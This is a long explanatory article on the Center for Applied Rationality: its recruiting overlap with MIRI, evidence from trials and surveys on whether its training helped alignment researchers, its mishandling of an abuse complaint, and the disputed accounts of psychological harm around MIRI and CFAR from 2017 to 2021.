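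The two descriptions are compatible because they mostly concern different years, but nobody has published figures for how the staff spent their time. The accounts for 2019 suggest a share much smaller than 60 per cent. The $215,000 that CFAR expected MIRI to repay for the two programmes was about 15 per cent of the $1.4 million CFAR had spent by the beginning of November. However, the repayment was for direct costs, so it probably leaves out most of the hours CFAR's own employees worked. Any percentage also depends on how one counts the ordinary workshops, since teaching double crux to a gifted programmer may also be recruiting if the programmer was given a place as a potential recruit.

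People who had worked at the two charities also disagreed about how much their staffs mixed. One said it was "not even close to true" that a typical CFAR employee and a typical MIRI employee interacted often. A MIRI researcher thought the shared lunch table alone made it nearly true, and added that MIRI had tried Circling at its research retreats more than once. The first person replied that the staffs had not shared a table during the speaker's first two years at CFAR, and that most MIRI employees hardly ever sat at it afterwards. The same person said Circling made up perhaps 3 per cent of the character of a CFAR staff retreat, so having it in common meant little more than both groups having eaten food. Someone else said they would be much more surprised to find Circling than food at an academic conference.

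The habits of the typical employee hardly mattered to a guest. CFAR had about eight full-time staff in October 2015 and nine people, three of them part-time, three years later. In groups this small, a few people who worked with both charities could connect them closely even if everyone else ate lunch separately. Salamon, who had come from MIRI, taught at AIRCS, and Shlegeris taught there while deciding whom MIRI should consider.

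### What guests could have known

In a December 2025 post for CFAR, Salamon described how she had judged guests at its workshops in general. Those she considered "the coolest", and so most deserving of attention and another invitation, included possible AI safety researchers, likely donors, people who might organise the alumni or visibly spread the group's culture, and others whose plans would already have made sense to rationalists and AI safety people. Someone who was good at making things, or did research in an unfamiliar way, might have broadened her horizons, but she was "too tired to really see or care about such". She thinks other staff and leading members of the community also judged people too narrowly, and that this narrowed the alumni community.

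She calls this a fault in how she treated people and does not say she was following a policy. Some guests wanted much the same thing as she did, since they had come to learn to be more rational so that they could do more good. The ranking would have mattered most to guests who had paid to come for another reason and got less of her attention without knowing why.

How much guests could find out about MIRI's recruiting depended on the programme. Applicants for MSFP could see MIRI's name in the title in most years, and MIRI had announced in July 2015 that it hoped to hire from the course. Programmers who came to AIRCS through a job application, as Milchior did, knew that MIRI was considering them, but not how the staff would decide or how good the applicants' chances were.

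The recruiting purpose was less clear to other guests at AIRCS. The former staff member remembers that the website stated it explicitly, and believes that all or most guests had a technical interview before they came, which would have been a strong hint. But on the 2023 version of its page *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, MIRI describes a gathering for discussion and "thinking tools" and does not mention jobs, though it may have changed the wording after the workshops stopped. MIRI published its blog post about potential hires in September 2018, seven months after the first workshop, so anyone who looked could have known from then on. In its August 2019 newsletter, CFAR offered computer scientists "a taste of research" and an overview of AI safety. It mentioned that eight former guests had found jobs in the field, but not that MIRI used the workshops to choose its staff.

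Mainline guests could read about CFAR's focus on AI safety from December 2016 onward. Salamon says she generally told guests when a purpose such as recruiting affected how she dealt with them. Sabien, who worked with her for three years, says some staff often did not make their purposes explicit. A reader added that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't. Guests who had read the 2016 posts could have guessed that Salamon would give more attention to mathematicians and programmers, but they had little reason to suspect that she would also give more to likely donors.

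## Whether the training made better alignment researchers

To study its effect on people, CFAR ran a small randomised trial in 2012, compared participants' answers before and after the workshops of 2014 and early 2015, and asked alumni about their careers in 2016 and 2017. It never measured how well participants did alignment research, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

### A trial with 32 people

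Admitting people at random is the cleanest way to separate the effect of a workshop from the effect of who attends it. CFAR did this at its first minicamps, giving places at random to 15 applicants and using 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, it saw no upward trend in income, happiness or exercise. Dan Keys, who was CFAR's research associate, reports in *2015 Longitudinal Study* that the trial found gains in emotional stability and in self-efficacy, people's belief that they can solve the problems they meet. Keys warned that a small sample and a long list of questions make false positives more likely.

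The trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. With groups of 15 and 17, a simple comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about one standard deviation, which would take an average person to the 84th percentile. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations as reliably, CFAR would have needed about 390 people in each group. CFAR knew that most results would be negative and ran the trial mainly to find out which effects were worth studying further.

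CFAR did not publish the results promptly. Someone from the comparison group complained about this on Less Wrong and said it made them trust CFAR's later data less. CFAR replied that it had thought the numbers too uninformative to write up, and that this had been a mistake. It hoped to run another trial when it had the money. But when it planned the next study, it decided that finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year would cost too much. It also considered surveying Less Wrong readers or rejected applicants for comparison, but decided against that too.

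### Before a workshop and a year after

Everyone who attended a four-day workshop between February 2014 and April 2015 was supposed to fill in one survey about a week beforehand and another about a year later. Of the 196 people who completed the first survey, 135 also took the second. Their average age was 27. The table shows some of the changes Keys found, measured in standard deviations of the pre-workshop scores.

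| Measure | Change | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| General self-efficacy | 0.16 | Yes |
| Emotional stability | 0.13 | Yes |
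| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations | 0.02 | No |
| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

Thirteen of the 24 measures improved significantly. If nobody had changed, about one would have done so by chance. The gain in conscientiousness would take an average participant to about the 59th percentile of the original group. Participants worked no longer than before, but on their most recent working day they had felt like doing the task in front of them 63 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent.

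The two largest changes are also the hardest to trust. CFAR teaches people to plan for obstacles and to treat their emotions as useful, so past participants know which answers to questions about these habits sound good. Keys made this point and advised readers to give the two results less weight. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, which would have been a better check, but that survey was unfinished when the study came out.

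Only a small part of the survey tested reasoning directly. To keep practice from affecting the results, CFAR gave each question to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half afterwards. On three of the four tests, participants showed no significant bias before the workshop, so it had nothing to reduce. The fourth was a puzzle. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes whether or not Anne is married, but most people say there is no way to tell. Of those asked before the workshop, 34 per cent got it right, compared with 43 per cent of those asked afterwards. With about sixty people in each group, the difference could easily be chance.

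Keys also considered whether the other gains might not have come from the workshop. People who ignored the second survey may have benefited less. If they had not benefited at all, the average gain in conscientiousness would fall from 0.24 to about 0.17, which would still be worth having. For the last two workshops, CFAR pressed people until 42 of 48 had answered, and the overall gain was the same as in the full sample. Growing older does not seem to explain the results either. Conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 standard deviations a year at the participants' age, and people who took the second survey later had not gained more.

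It is harder to rule out that people sign up when their lives are going badly and would have felt better a year later anyway. Keys noted that many participants sign up months ahead, which gives them time to recover before the first survey, and asked five CFAR staff members whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point. Their guesses nearly cancelled out. This evidence is weak, and participants' feeling of being stuck was among the things that improved most.

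Attending a workshop probably helped many of these people. It is less clear that the classes were responsible, because CFAR deliberately counted every way a workshop might help, including new friends and a better opinion of oneself. The share of participants in a romantic relationship rose from 58 to 67 per cent, which seems to account for their greater satisfaction with their romantic lives. CFAR did not focus the study on how accurately people form beliefs or on what they achieve in the world. The results therefore support the claim that adults can change after a few days, mostly in their confidence and working habits, but the study barely tested their judgement.

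### Short courses against biased thinking

Psychologists elsewhere have better evidence about improving judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) had people play a computer game or watch an instructional video once, then tested them for several common biases. One experiment covered anchoring (staying too close to the first number you hear), projection (assuming that others think as you do) and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type). The game reduced these biases by about 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent in the long term, according to Medical Xpress (2016). The video reduced them by 25 and 19 per cent.

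These are large effects for a single session, and most attempts have achieved less. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 54 randomised trials of games, videos, classes and group discussions, with 10,941 participants in total. *Can We Train Students' Brains to Be Less Biased?*, an article about the review, calls the average improvement small but significant.

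Longer teaching may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Debias Reasoning* (Bishop et al., 2026) compared students who had a semester of training in particular rules of reasoning to students in other philosophy classes. The trained students learned each rule and then practised recognising situations where people tend to forget it. Where the training worked, it reduced biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the effect lasted up to 16 months. It failed for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of bad luck makes good luck more likely. If students chose their own classes, the groups may have differed from the start, but that would be hard pressed to explain all of an effect this large. A semester allows far more practice than a class of an hour or so at a CFAR workshop.

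Forecasting is closer to what CFAR meant by "Brier-boosting". The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to predict political and economic events for a tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Randomly chosen volunteers got less than an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning. Over four years their Brier scores were between 6 and 11 per cent better than those of untrained forecasters. The organisers scored the predictions against real events, so the result did not depend on participants' opinions of the training.

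Adults can therefore learn within hours to judge some things better, and CFAR's premise was reasonable on this point. But these researchers tested particular lessons with particular exercises, so their success does not show that CFAR's classes worked.

### From a test to a research problem

Scoring well on a test soon after a lesson is much easier than using the lesson months later on a problem that looks nothing like it. In the best-known experiment on this, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) trained business students with a game made for American intelligence analysts. The game was designed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already think. In a separate course, the students also worked on a case about a racing team that must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing is the better choice in the case, which its author modelled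 on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Some students happened to get the case before the training and others after it, and nobody told them the two were connected, according to PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* reports that trained students were 29 per cent less likely to choose to race and wrote fewer arguments supporting racing. The effect was as strong after six weeks or more as after 11 days. CFAR would have wanted to show the same kind of lasting effect in its own graduates.

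*Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a review of the field, found only 12 studies that properly tested whether training to reduce bias lasts or carries over, and just one tested whether it carries over to different tasks. The review gives the reduction in the racing case as 19 per cent, perhaps because it counts percentage points. The reviewers also suspect that students may have learned a narrow trick, which is to look for evidence against the obvious answer. That would still be useful to a researcher. But students in the racing case could find the information they needed to make the right decision, whereas in alignment that information often does not exist yet.

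CFAR came closest to testing whether its training made better alignment researchers in September 2016, when it ran a workshop for machine learning researchers. It mainly wanted them to think more carefully about the effects of AI. In its 2017 impact report, CFAR admitted that it had found it hard to tell whether the workshop had done this. It could detect job changes much more easily than improvements in how well people did their jobs.

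The remaining evidence is testimony from MIRI researchers, some of which CFAR (2017) collected in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of MIRI's research output was due to what its staff had gained from CFAR. He thought, for example, that double crux had helped researchers work together. Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's work on machine learning, estimated that she had become 15 to 20 per cent more productive. When she was stuck, she used an introspective technique called focusing, in which she asked herself why she thought something was possible and waited to see what came to mind. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, used internal double crux, a staged dialogue between two of his own conflicting views, to find a new way to frame a research question.

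These accounts are specific and come from people who knew their own work well, so they make it plausible that the techniques help at least some people with mathematics. But nobody had a measure of MIRI's output, so the 5 per cent figure could not be calculated, and CFAR was choosing examples of its success. A researcher who gets unstuck after half an hour of introspection also cannot know whether a walk would have worked as well.

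No study has tested the claim that alignment needs good judgement more than most fields do. The experiments that worked all used questions whose answers could eventually be checked, and the training game gave players feedback as they played. Alignment researchers get little feedback, which may make good judgement more necessary for them but also gives them fewer chances to practise it.

### Who would have come anyway

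Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 people attend a workshop and 10 of them later work on alignment. If 8 would have done so anyway, the workshop added 2. At $3,900 a place, the 100 places would cost $390,000. That is $39,000 for each alignment researcher among the alumni, but $195,000 for each one the workshop added. A donor who values the research highly might still think $195,000 a good price.

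Such a small difference would have been hard to detect in a randomised trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 8 to 10 per cent, CFAR would have needed about 3,200 people in each group, far more than have ever attended its longer programmes. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 2 to 10 per cent, it would have needed only about 135 in each group. The summer fellows programme alone turned away some 140 applicants in 2018, and CFAR could have chosen at random which borderline applicants to admit, then followed both those it admitted and those it rejected.

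CFAR relied on what its alumni told it. In May 2016 and June 2017 it asked them whether they were doing more good because of CFAR, and its staff then judged each answer. People qualified if their path looked valuable and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR had played a significant part in the change. CFAR counted 159 of its 894 alumni, or 18 per cent. Fifteen had worked at or with MIRI, and 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but did not yet have a job or a record in the field. Another 32 qualified mainly because of their donations, for which the minimum was $5,000 or a plan to give 5 per cent of their income. Thirteen had gone on to work with CFAR or the summer camps connected with it.

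The total could be too low, since about half of the alumni did not reply and some replies gave too little detail to count. It could also be too high, because CFAR was judging its own work and accepted careers that had hardly begun. People who were already involved with effective altruism or the rationality community were more likely to make the list (32 per cent, compared with 14 per cent of the others). On a scale CFAR had devised, the special programmes on AI produced about 3.3 times as much "increase in expected impact" per participant as mainline workshops did. But unlike the workshops, these programmes picked people for their interest in AI and their ability to work on it.

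CFAR then asked for interviews with 29 of the alumni whose work it thought most valuable. It dropped five because CFAR seemed to have had little effect on their paths, and two more did not reply or did not want a profile. It asked interviewees what they would be doing if they had never come across CFAR. It reasoned that people like to think they would have done well anyway, which should offset their wish to be polite to CFAR. Of the 22 people it profiled, 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 knew about the subject before they attended, and for 8 it was already a major focus. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as promising when they arrived.

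So the workshops probably didn't often turn people new to the subject into safety researchers, but they could still have helped people who were hesitating. Benya Fallenstein had already worked with MIRI from the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she felt unable to leave her doctoral programme and did not know why. After a workshop in July 2013, a CFAR staff member helped her use the technique of goal factoring to work out what was wrong. She found she could fix the problems and went to MIRI, where she became the lead researcher on agent foundations. Soares said that without her he would have joined at least a couple of years later.

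Others gave CFAR their own estimates of how it had changed their chances of joining MIRI. Patrick LaVictoire thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30 to about 60 per cent, though he did not trust himself to be accurate. Taylor thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that she would never have joined without her workshop. If both are right, CFAR added between 0.4 and 0.8 of a researcher through the two of them. That is a small number, but MIRI had only six research fellows at the time, and Soares believed that it would not have found replacements for people who stayed away.

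The 2015 summer programme mostly helped Garrabrant join MIRI sooner. He attended with a year of graduate school left, having already made progress on some of MIRI's problems, and then finished his doctorate in five months. He guessed that otherwise he would probably have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. At MIRI he was the main person behind logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares considered it MIRI's most important result in five years. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logic student at Berkeley, had expected to need several more years of study before he could contribute, but at the same programme he realised that he did not have to wait for permission.

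In most of these stories the workshop changed a decision. Sometimes a technique helped, but so did conversations, and MIRI's researchers were often present. A good careers adviser with contacts at MIRI might have done much the same for less money. CFAR's supporters could answer that people may be more willing to rethink their plans after several days away from their usual lives.

### What a funder's survey adds

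Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, which put CFAR in its second tier of influences, mostly captured events from 2015 to 2018, according to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*. That period includes CFAR's busiest years of recruiting. Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to name the things in their whole lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents named CFAR among their top four, but the answers varied so widely, from medical school to supportive parents, that CFAR still placed fourth among the organisations, writings and forums that Open Philanthropy was tracking.

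When people named AIRCS or the summer fellows programme, Open Philanthropy split the credit equally between MIRI and CFAR, as Salamon had recommended, so part of CFAR's score comes from programmes that people attended because of AI. In answers to the same question about respondents' lives, conversations and other direct contact with particular people got about 30 per cent of the credit that Rose could assign to a category, compared with about 40 per cent for organisations. Some individuals got as much credit as entire organisations. This fits the idea that workshops helped largely by bringing people together, although someone who changed career because of a person they met at CFAR might have credited either that person or CFAR.

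### Learning by doing research

Newcomers can now also enter the field through MATS, which pairs them with experienced researchers who supervise them on a real project. It began in the winter of 2021–22, nearly two years after CFAR's workshops had stopped. MSFP fellows also did original research, but their whole programme lasted only two or three weeks.

*Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses survey answers from 106 alumni, grouped by the latest round they attended. About 56 of the 73 from the fourth to seventh rounds had published something, but only about 12 of the 33 from the eighth had, presumably because they had had less time. In every group, at least 83 per cent reported a connection with an AI safety organisation and at least half reported one with a leading AI company. These shares add up to well over 100 per cent, so they can't both describe people's current jobs. Elsewhere, the analysis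 puts the share of alumni working at a safety organisation at 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the group.

Most CFAR workshops cannot match these figures, but the comparison is unfair. MATS chooses people who already want to do this work, while a mainline workshop also took teachers, students and hobbyists. There were also far more jobs in AI safety by 2025 than in 2015. Alumni with good news are also more likely to answer surveys. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46 per cent of alumni from the first four programmes replied to an earlier survey, a lower rate than in CFAR's before-and-after study.

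Among the ways alumni said MATS had helped them, better research or technical skills received the most mentions, with 32, while a stronger CV had 30, professional connections 24, and a reference from a mentor 21. So although MATS is a research programme, much of its help consists of introducing people and vouching for them. It is easier to judge than CFAR because its participants produce papers. Strangers can read a paper and decide whether it is any good, but they cannot check a participant's feeling of having become a clearer thinker. A published paper may still be irrelevant to the dangers of advanced AI, so MATS has a feedback problem too.

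### What CFAR did not write down

CFAR might also have contributed to research by publishing what it discovered about thinking. In a public Q&A in December 2019, *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, Ben Pace argued that it had largely stopped trying to do this. He had found CFAR's events useful and thought it should get funding, but felt it had in some ways "given up on the goals of science" and behaved more like a private company. In his view, the staff learned valuable things that outsiders could neither check nor build on. He guessed that at least a quarter of the people at recent events had not read the Sequences, and worried that they felt no need to turn their insights into explicit arguments.

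Pace did not demand a randomised trial for every idea, and he was willing to let a group explore in private for perhaps five years before it shared something others could use. CFAR was already more than seven years old. He compared it with MIRI, whose technical papers had mostly baffled him for years until it published *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts explaining the research. Unless CFAR also produced something others could use, he wrote, he could not tell it apart from the many people who had set out to understand their own minds and lost touch with reality.

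Salamon replied that CFAR had already been planning to move in the direction Pace wanted, and that it would take longer than a year. But she distinguished between producing knowledge and educating people who would produce it. She said that educating them was part of CFAR's main goal, and she believed that a good number of AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for their ability to do research. A colleague said that CFAR was "in the business of helping create scientists". Salamon added that even in 2013 many guests had not read Yudkowsky's Sequences, partly because CFAR wanted to reach people for whom the essays did not immediately click.

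The colleague used Circling as an example. Early research ideas are often hard to put into words, and the staff had noticed that many promising people were bad at sensing what others felt. They hoped that practising this would help researchers share half-formed hunches, so they turned to specialists in it, even though these specialists had no interest in research. The colleague conceded that CFAR had not explained this well even to its own staff, and that for a while it had employed a few people who seemed to care about Circling for its own sake.

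One reader thought CFAR had reasons to expect that Circling would train a useful skill, but then assumed that it did without checking. Another defender of the practice listed some evidence, including the approval of people they respected, a few realisations of their own, and two conversations with strangers who had seemed unusually perceptive and turned out to be experienced Circlers. The defender agreed that this was much weaker evidence than a large result that outsiders could verify.

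Salamon's distinction is fair, since a good teacher need not publish. But CFAR published little, so it had to show its worth through its students, and its studies of them could not separate the effects of its teaching from the qualities they already had. The *Participant Handbook* later published the techniques, but its strongest evidence came from other people's experiments.

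## Complaints of misconduct and psychological harm, 2017 to 2021

CFAR brought strangers together for days of personal conversation and often invited those who fitted in to return as volunteers. This made its events friendly but also gave manipulative people an opportunity to exploit others. In September 2018 people publicly accused a regular at CFAR events of abuse, and CFAR admitted that it had mishandled an earlier complaint about him. In 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, described her 2017 psychotic breakdown and linked it to the culture around MIRI and CFAR.

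### The complaint that CFAR mishandled

The man, whom CFAR's statements call Brent, began commenting on Less Wrong in 2012 and moved into a shared rationalist house in Berkeley two years later. He attended two CFAR workshops and worked as a volunteer or contractor at three other events, including the 2015 summer fellows programme and a 2017 camp for high-school students. Many of the staff sometimes found him manipulative or unethical and kept him away from some events, but they had no consistent policy. He told several of them that he wanted to take "control of CFAR", which most of them understood as an unwanted offer of help. Nobody looked up what he had written online. If they had, CFAR later said, they might have learned that several earlier communities had thrown him out.

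In 2017 CFAR appointed three unpaid volunteers, one of them a CFAR employee, to a panel that heard disputes among its alumni. In January 2018 one of Brent's former partners brought allegations of abuse against him to the panel. In April the panel advised CFAR not to ban him, and CFAR's leaders accepted the advice. The summary they read did not mention the allegations, which the panel had left out to protect people's privacy. CFAR later wrote that the summary repeated Brent's own stories about himself almost word for word, and that its leaders should have noticed. Brent attended at least two more parties held after workshops, either while the panel was considering the complaint or after it had reported.

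Three posts on Medium made the allegations public that September. The panel responded in an email to people in the community, naming the accuser, who had relied on its discretion. It also presented a narrow decision about access to CFAR events as something like a verdict on Brent, and claimed that the posts contained nothing new. Two days later CFAR disbanded the panel, banned Brent provisionally and apologised. It said the panel had not in fact known about the behaviour described in the posts. But in a fuller account in March 2019, CFAR acknowledged that most of the information in one of the three posts had been in the original complaint.

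By then CFAR considered the allegations credible and said it believed Brent had physically, sexually and emotionally abused at least two of his partners. It knew of no serious harm from his dealings with CFAR itself. But many people said they had met him at a CFAR event or trusted him more because they had seen him at one, and CFAR thought it might well have contributed to harm in this way.

CFAR regarded its decision to let Brent help at the high-school camp as particularly unwise. While there, he invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp's director for permission. Other staff intervened, though the student had already decided not to go and does not believe they were harmed. CFAR stopped inviting Brent to youth programmes but did not ban him from its other events, which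 it later saw as another mistake.

Some staff felt that he had manipulated them, for instance into ignoring their gut reactions to what he said, although CFAR taught people to consult such reactions, a skill it called the inner simulator. CFAR concluded that it had relied too much on its staff's judgement and too little on procedures that still work when somebody is manipulating the people who run them. For example, the panel had no rule about when to contact an accused person's other former partners, who might have revealed a pattern. CFAR had not asked the panel to find out how such investigations are normally done.

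In response, CFAR became more cautious about invitations and made it easier for staff to veto a guest or record a concern. It also provided a contact at another charity for people who did not want to write to CFAR. Later in 2019 it reported that it had reformed its rules on hiring, admissions and conduct.

One critic considered the March account candid but far too late. In September CFAR must already have known about Brent's work at its events, his friendships with staff and the incident at the camp, yet its first statements mentioned none of this. In January 2019 CFAR still told newsletter readers that it was trying to understand what had happened. The March account's main author said that he and Salamon had probably spent hundreds of hours on it and had tried hard not to protect CFAR's reputation. That may be true, but the public had only the incomplete version for six months. The critic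 also wanted an outsider to check whether the reforms worked, since CFAR was evaluating them itself.

### The statements about Valentine Smith

In its December 2025 fundraising post, CFAR said it was considering bringing Smith, one of its four founders, back onto its workshop staff. Salamon recalled that seven years earlier CFAR had publicly said he would have no staff or volunteer role but was still welcome in the alumni community. She wanted to be just as public about her new intention, and thought a fundraising post was an honourable place for it because anybody who objected could decline to donate. She added that she and others had worked closely with him for two years at LARC/Bramble, a smaller organisation that grew out of CFAR, and that she had found this comfortable and wholesome.

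### Taylor's account

Taylor had been one of the success stories in CFAR's 2017 case studies. In October 2021 she published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. Zoe Curzi had just described her time at Leverage Research, another Bay Area group that combined psychological self-improvement with a plan to save the world. A commenter had argued that established rationalist communities had norms that prevented what Curzi described. Taylor disagreed, and thought most of what people found bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

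She had joined MIRI in 2015, when she also had an offer from Google, and did some of her best research there. By her account, things changed in 2017, when leaders at MIRI and CFAR began to expect human-level AI much sooner. MIRI told its researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. It told them to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

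Taylor doubted the shorter forecasts and wanted to write a blog post giving her own. She says others pressured her not to, arguing that a real conversation about the subject among rationalists would bring AI sooner and make it more dangerous. Somebody in the community told her that she must think she was better at a certain kind of reasoning than Yudkowsky. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this argument.

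An organisation that thinks its research could speed up a dangerous technology has good reason to keep some of it secret. Taylor objected that MIRI's secrecy also hid the information staff needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary. They had to trust the leaders instead. Taylor thought MIRI would probably not have hired her if she had been the type to trust her own judgement over an organisation's.

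In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break. She had taken psychedelic drugs to try to fix several deep psychological problems at once, an attempt she later called overly ambitious. She came to believe that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed large parts of the world with her mind. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, then two weeks in a halfway house, and was severely depressed for months.

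Taylor also wrote that at least three more people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR had spent time in psychiatric institutions, and that at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time. Another person, who had attended several CFAR events, became paranoid, attacked a mental health worker and went to jail, she wrote, and two long-standing contributors to Less Wrong had killed themselves. She associated both deaths with a group around a blogger known as Ziz. Police had arrested some members of the group at a protest against CFAR in 2019. Taylor acknowledged that many of these people had never worked for either charity, which made it hard to hold the charities responsible.

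Taylor knew firsthand how she was treated at MIRI and what people told her, but some of her claims depend on how she interpreted it. The table gives four examples, one from a second post she published in December 2021. It mentions Michael Vassar, a former head of the Singularity Institute whom she was working with at the time.

| What Taylor heard | How she interpreted it | Reply or correction |
|---|---|---|
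| Salamon said Vassar was causing somebody at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head" | CFAR's head wanted everybody to agree on one leader | Salamon says she was worried that Vassar's criticism was one-sided |
| A CFAR instructor agreed that the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk | CFAR and Leverage had the same plan for their people | Salamon says some people had this plan, but CFAR usually accepted people who did not change |
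| Soares described a way for "we" to use advanced AI to make the future safe | MIRI had its own plan to save the world, in which a small group would take it over | Soares says "we" meant humanity and the plan was only an example |
| Somebody at MIRI talked to her about designs for human-level AI | MIRI already knew of one that would work | Taylor later changed "claim" to "implicature", meaning that nobody had said so outright |

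Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, was reluctant to reply because a former employer who argues with every complaint may discourage people from complaining. He thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he recognised some of the conversations and felt that she had misunderstood him. He recalled regular misunderstandings in the period before she left. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his comment. Such misunderstandings could arise without either of them being dishonest, and a rule against discussing one's work with colleagues must have made them harder to clear up.

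In October she wrote that she had imagined a MIRI executive having her killed, but she called this a paranoid fantasy and said she would have bet strongly against it. In December she went further and said she had had reason to fear for her life if she published certain criticisms.

The December post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), also explains more specifically how the work could have affected Taylor. MIRI expected its researchers to think about AI strategy, including the possibility that a badly designed AI might torture enormous numbers of people. People at MIRI thought this unlikely but bad enough to plan for. Taylor regarded her delusion that she had created hell as a natural extension of this work.

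That plausibly explains the content of her delusion, but it does not establish what made her ill. Psychotic people build their delusions from whatever is familiar to them, and a nun who believes she is damned did not necessarily fall ill because of her religion. Still, having to imagine such things for a job, while losing sleep and feeling personally responsible for preventing them, is likely to be hard on anyone already vulnerable.

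Taylor did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and had no reason to think that either would have been better for her intellectually. She also thought that ordinary companies often damage their employees' mental health, and asked readers not to look for scapegoats.

### The argument about Michael Vassar

The most influential reply came from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and rationalist blogger, who thought Taylor had left out the main cause. He said Vassar had come to see MIRI and CFAR as corrupt, like the rest of society. He claimed that Vassar and his friends encouraged people connected with the two charities to distrust them and take drugs, and that this had led to several psychotic episodes. Alexander believed that most, and maybe all, of the people Taylor had in mind had been involved with Vassar's circle or Ziz's. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for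 every point, and said that Vassar had been kind to him and did not cause psychosis on purpose.

Many readers took this as a refutation. Taylor noted that by December her post's score on Less Wrong had fallen from above 200 to 61, while Alexander's comment stood at 382.

Taylor had good answers to parts of Alexander's account. She had been taking psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar. When she fell ill, friends looked after her at home for about a week and then, in contact with Vassar, sent her to a psychiatric hospital. This does not fit Alexander's description of a circle that kept people away from treatment. Two others who had been psychotic and had talked with Vassar a lot said he was not the main cause. A third person said a fixation on Vassar had helped bring on his episode, but he had hardly spoken to Vassar. Taylor also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who had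 become psychotic without talking much to either Vassar or Ziz.

Alexander added an update to his comment after speaking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. The two agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the rationalist network. It included many mathematically minded people and some whom Vassar had influenced, but Vassar might not have been central to it. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people spread, and Vassar still denied it.

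Taylor argued that some of her critics were inconsistent in blaming Vassar. They had laughed at people at Leverage for fearing that others could plant harmful things in their minds, but now claimed that conversations with Vassar could drive people mad. She argued that if such influence is possible, it deserves serious study and Leverage was not so foolish to worry about it, and if it is not, the case against Vassar fails. Alexander conceded that he was somewhat inconsistent and said he preferred that to settling the question too early. Another commenter suggested that perhaps one person in ten thousand has this effect on others, which would make it sensible to worry about Vassar and silly to worry about nearly everybody else. This removes the contradiction but provides no evidence that Vassar is such a person.

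They also disagreed about what her colleagues should have done. Taylor thought she would have been safer if people had been willing to discuss her strange ideas about "auras" and mental influence, as people at Leverage were, instead of calling her crazy. Alexander thought MIRI had been right to be concerned and, as he read her account, to steer her towards ordinary medical treatment. He is a psychiatrist, which gives his view some weight here, and Taylor herself came to think that sending her to hospital had been reasonable.

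### What former CFAR staff recognised

Taylor had worked at MIRI but knew CFAR mostly as a visitor. A pseudonymous commenter, writing as an insider, described working at CFAR much more harshly. The main complaint was about "debugging", in which one person questions another to find and fix whatever is holding them back. The commenter claimed that leaders debugged junior staff, who could hardly refuse, and that staff had to take part in Circling with people who had power over them. The commenter also claimed that psychedelic use was common among the leaders, and that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI in some capacity, and who had not listened to Vassar, had had psychotic episodes.

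Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR full-time from October 2015 to October 2018, responded to the list item by item. He could not think of anyone he had worked with closely who had a psychotic break. He had not seen a culture of drug-taking, and remembered staff discouraging guests who brought up psychedelics. He said his ties to friends and family outside the movement had grown stronger while he was at CFAR. But the complaint about Circling was close to his experience. After new colleagues joined, he had stopped attending the sessions for several months, until CFAR told him attending was part of his job. He also thought there was some truth in the claim that junior employees found it hard to keep their minds private.

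Eli Tyre, who worked at CFAR from 2016 to 2020, recognised much less of the commenter's account. He knew of no employee who had a psychotic episode while working there or afterwards, and said that Salamon had always respected his limits. He objected to the phrase "rank-and-file" because CFAR had never had more than 10 or 11 people, who took turns leading projects. But he agreed that the staff greatly respected Salamon and often deferred to her, which may have made her hard to refuse even without fixed ranks.

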